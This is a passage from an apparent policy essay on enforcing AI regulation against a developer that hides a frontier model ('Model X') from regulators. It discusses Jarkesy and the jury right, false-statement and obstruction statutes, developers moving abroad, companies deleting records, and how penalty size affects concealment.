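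An AI agency could copy that procedure, but doing so would put little pressure on Company A during Model X's four months. If the agency fined the company on day 30, the company could wait to be sued. Under the FCC's procedure, the Justice Department has five years to sue, and it can decide not to, perhaps because the company has friends in the administration. Congress could let the agency bring its own lawsuits, an option the Congressional Research Service raises. A law that sends the government to court from the start, as the FRONTIER Act does, avoids the *Jarkesy* problem but is no faster.

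The right to a jury may depend on what the fine is for. In the 1970s, the Supreme Court let an agency impose penalties under workplace safety rules that had no common-law equivalent, and *Jarkesy* didn't overrule that decision. A fine for refusing to let inspectors in is similar to those penalties, but a fine for a false answer closely resembles one for fraud. Congress would take a risk by relying on this distinction. Orders that keep a model off the market are not money penalties, so they raise a much smaller Seventh Amendment problem, which is another reason to prefer them.

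Under section 1001 of the federal criminal code, anyone who knowingly and wilfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can already go to prison for up to five years, even if they weren't under oath. The section also covers concealing a material fact by a "trick, scheme, or device". But a federal appeals court held in 2008, in a case about a government official's golf trip, that concealment is a crime only if the law required the person to disclose the fact. No federal law requires Company A to report Model X, so it can legally stay silent today, but a notification duty would make that silence illegal.

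Destroying or falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. Prison matters here because executives serve their sentences themselves, while shareholders pay a company's fines. Prosecutors would still have to prove what the executive knew, and a summary that describes "our most capable internal systems" without naming any may be misleading even if every sentence in it is true.

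### Whether harsh penalties backfire

One objection is that developers will move abroad. Moving would be hard for Company A, which would have to rebuild a 140-megawatt data centre and get export licences for much of its technology. If the rule applied to every model sold in the United States, wherever it was trained, Company A would still have to give regulators access to Model X to sell it to Americans. Foreign drug factories likewise admit FDA inspectors because they want to sell in the United States.

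The objection is stronger in Europe, where a company can survive losing the market. In 2024, Meta withheld its new multimodal models from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. A developer that never offers Model X in Europe escapes the fine and probably the Commission's testing power, since both depend on the model being on the European market. High penalties could leave the Commission knowing less about the strongest models.

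A company could also keep its headquarters and customers in America and run only its internal models overseas, so a law would have to cover models that a company or its affiliates use anywhere in the world. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department issued an interim rule in November 2026 against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which suggests how quickly computing moves to places the rules don't cover.

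The worry that companies will record less is better founded. For years, Google's internal chats deleted themselves after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting, and the company relied on employees to save relevant ones during lawsuits. In 2023, a judge in a case brought by Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google's case. The next year, the judge in the government's case over Google's search business criticised how far the company went to avoid creating written records, but did not punish it for that.

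A badly set penalty can encourage concealment. Suppose a transcript would prove an offence carrying a $1.5 billion fine, but the fine for losing the transcript is $1 million. The company would be better off losing it. The penalty for a missing record therefore has to be at least as severe as the penalty for what the record might have shown, and an adverse inference does this automatically.

A law that requires specific records, such as evaluation results and access logs, also leaves Company A less choice about what to record. The company can still tell staff to discuss their worries about Model X in person, and no statute can make engineers write down what they fear. An agency that needs candid messages should be lenient with a company whose own staff found a problem, wrote it up and reported it, even when the report reveals a mistake. ARI's blueprint would protect good-faith corrections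 of filings in this way. The Medicare intrusion is known only because OpenAI reviewed its old training runs, and a company that expected the maximum fine for every incident it found might not have looked.
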